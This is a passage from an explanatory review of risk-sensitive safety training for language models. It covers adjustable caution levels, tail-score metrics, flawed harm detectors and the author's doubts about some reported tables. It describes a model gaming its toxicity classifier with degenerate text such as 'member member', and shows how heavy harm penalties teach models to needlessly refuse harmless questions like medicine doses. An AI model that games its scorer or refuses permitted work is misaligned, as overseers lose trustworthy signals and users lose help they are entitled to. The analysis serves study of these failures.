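| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Blend of two models with fixed levels | 7.20 | 8.54 |
| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
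| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The adjustable model nearly matched separate models, and raising its setting, α, from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered its average over the worst 20% from 8.55 to 6.12. Blending did worse partly because it can't easily produce an answer that both models rarely give. If two models favour opposite extremes and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time, a halfway blend gives that answer only about 5% of the time.

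The table gives little reason to choose a less cautious setting, though. The model trained on the worst 10% was within 0.1 of the best score even when the test covered the worst 80%. The main reason to use an adjustable model is to keep answers helpful in low-risk uses, and this score doesn't measure helpfulness. The film reviews provide better evidence for an adjustable model, which scored 0.90 over the worst 80% of answers, compared with 0.79 for the most cautious fixed model.

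Liu and colleagues also tested models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, but these results need checking. In the harm table, all 20 scores for models with fixed levels are exactly 0.05 higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for Pythia-70M, and 18 are exactly 0.11 higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs, so separately trained models would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts. One possible explanation is an error in compiling the tables. Until someone reproduces the results, they add little independent support.

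#### What these tails can detect

Liu and colleagues report average scores over the tail, not how often the models gave harmful answers. In the earlier example, a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 lowers the average over the worst 20% by only 0.0055, far less than the variation between training runs. The experiments therefore test how well the method reduces fairly common harm.

They also calculate CVaR for each prompt and then average over prompts, which lets safe prompts offset dangerous ones. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is provocative and draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, while the others never do. At α = 1%, the provocative prompt scores −10, the others score +1, and the average is 0.89. A smaller α doesn't change the average. Pooling all the answers instead would give a score of −10 at α = 0.01%, because the worst 0.01% of answers would all be harmful.

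Liu and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing α and note that fields using CVaR have no generally accepted one. They warn that someone could raise α to make a model less careful. For high-stakes uses, they recommend limiting users to a tested range of α, recording their choices, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

### When a learned model judges what is unsafe

A sensor can usually detect a robot's collision, but language model training relies on another network to score answers as harmful, so that network's mistakes lead to mistakes in the penalty.

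Suppose a harm detector catches 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. If 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, a million answers include 100 harmful ones. The detector flags 99 of those and about 1,000 harmless answers, so 91% of the penalties fall on harmless answers. This share rises as the model improves and real harm becomes rarer. Methods that concentrate on the worst-scoring answers also concentrate on these false positives.

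It can be worse for the detector to miss a harmful answer than to flag a harmless one. The model receives its usual reward for the harmful answer, and training can then make such answers more common. Because nonsense and irrelevant text also tend to score badly, Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds for a bad answer low enough to exclude most of it, knowing that they would miss some harmful answers.

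A useless answer can also get a good score. In the DistilGPT2 experiment, which had no KL penalty, the trained model typically completed "This man is a" with "member member" or "contributor contributor", and the toxicity classifier gave this text a good score.

A second judge can reveal some of these problems. Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of the answers. It slightly preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one on the harm dataset and strongly preferred the adjustable one to the original model. These results make it less likely that the gains come only from exploiting the first scorer, but both judges may make the same errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed.

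All of these experiments score text. They provide no figures on penalties for unauthorised actions by AI agents, such as changing files outside their task.

### Needless refusals

If training penalizes only harm, a language model can score well by refusing every request. Even if training also rewards helpfulness, a large enough penalty for harm makes refusal the better choice for many harmless prompts.

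Suppose a useful answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −10. The model scores higher on average by answering whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 11. If a harmful answer scores −1,000, the model should answer only when the chance is below about 1 in 1,000. It would then refuse a type of question with a 1 in 500 risk of harm, giving up 499 useful answers to prevent one harmful answer. This is reasonable if the harmful answer is as bad as losing 1,000 useful ones, but not if it is only as bad as losing ten.

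Errors in the harm score make this worse. Suppose answers to questions about medicine doses are always harmless, but the detector flags 1% of them. With a penalty of 10, answering earns an average reward of 0.89, so the model answers. But with a penalty of 1,000, the average falls to about −9, and the model learns to refuse questions that carry no risk.
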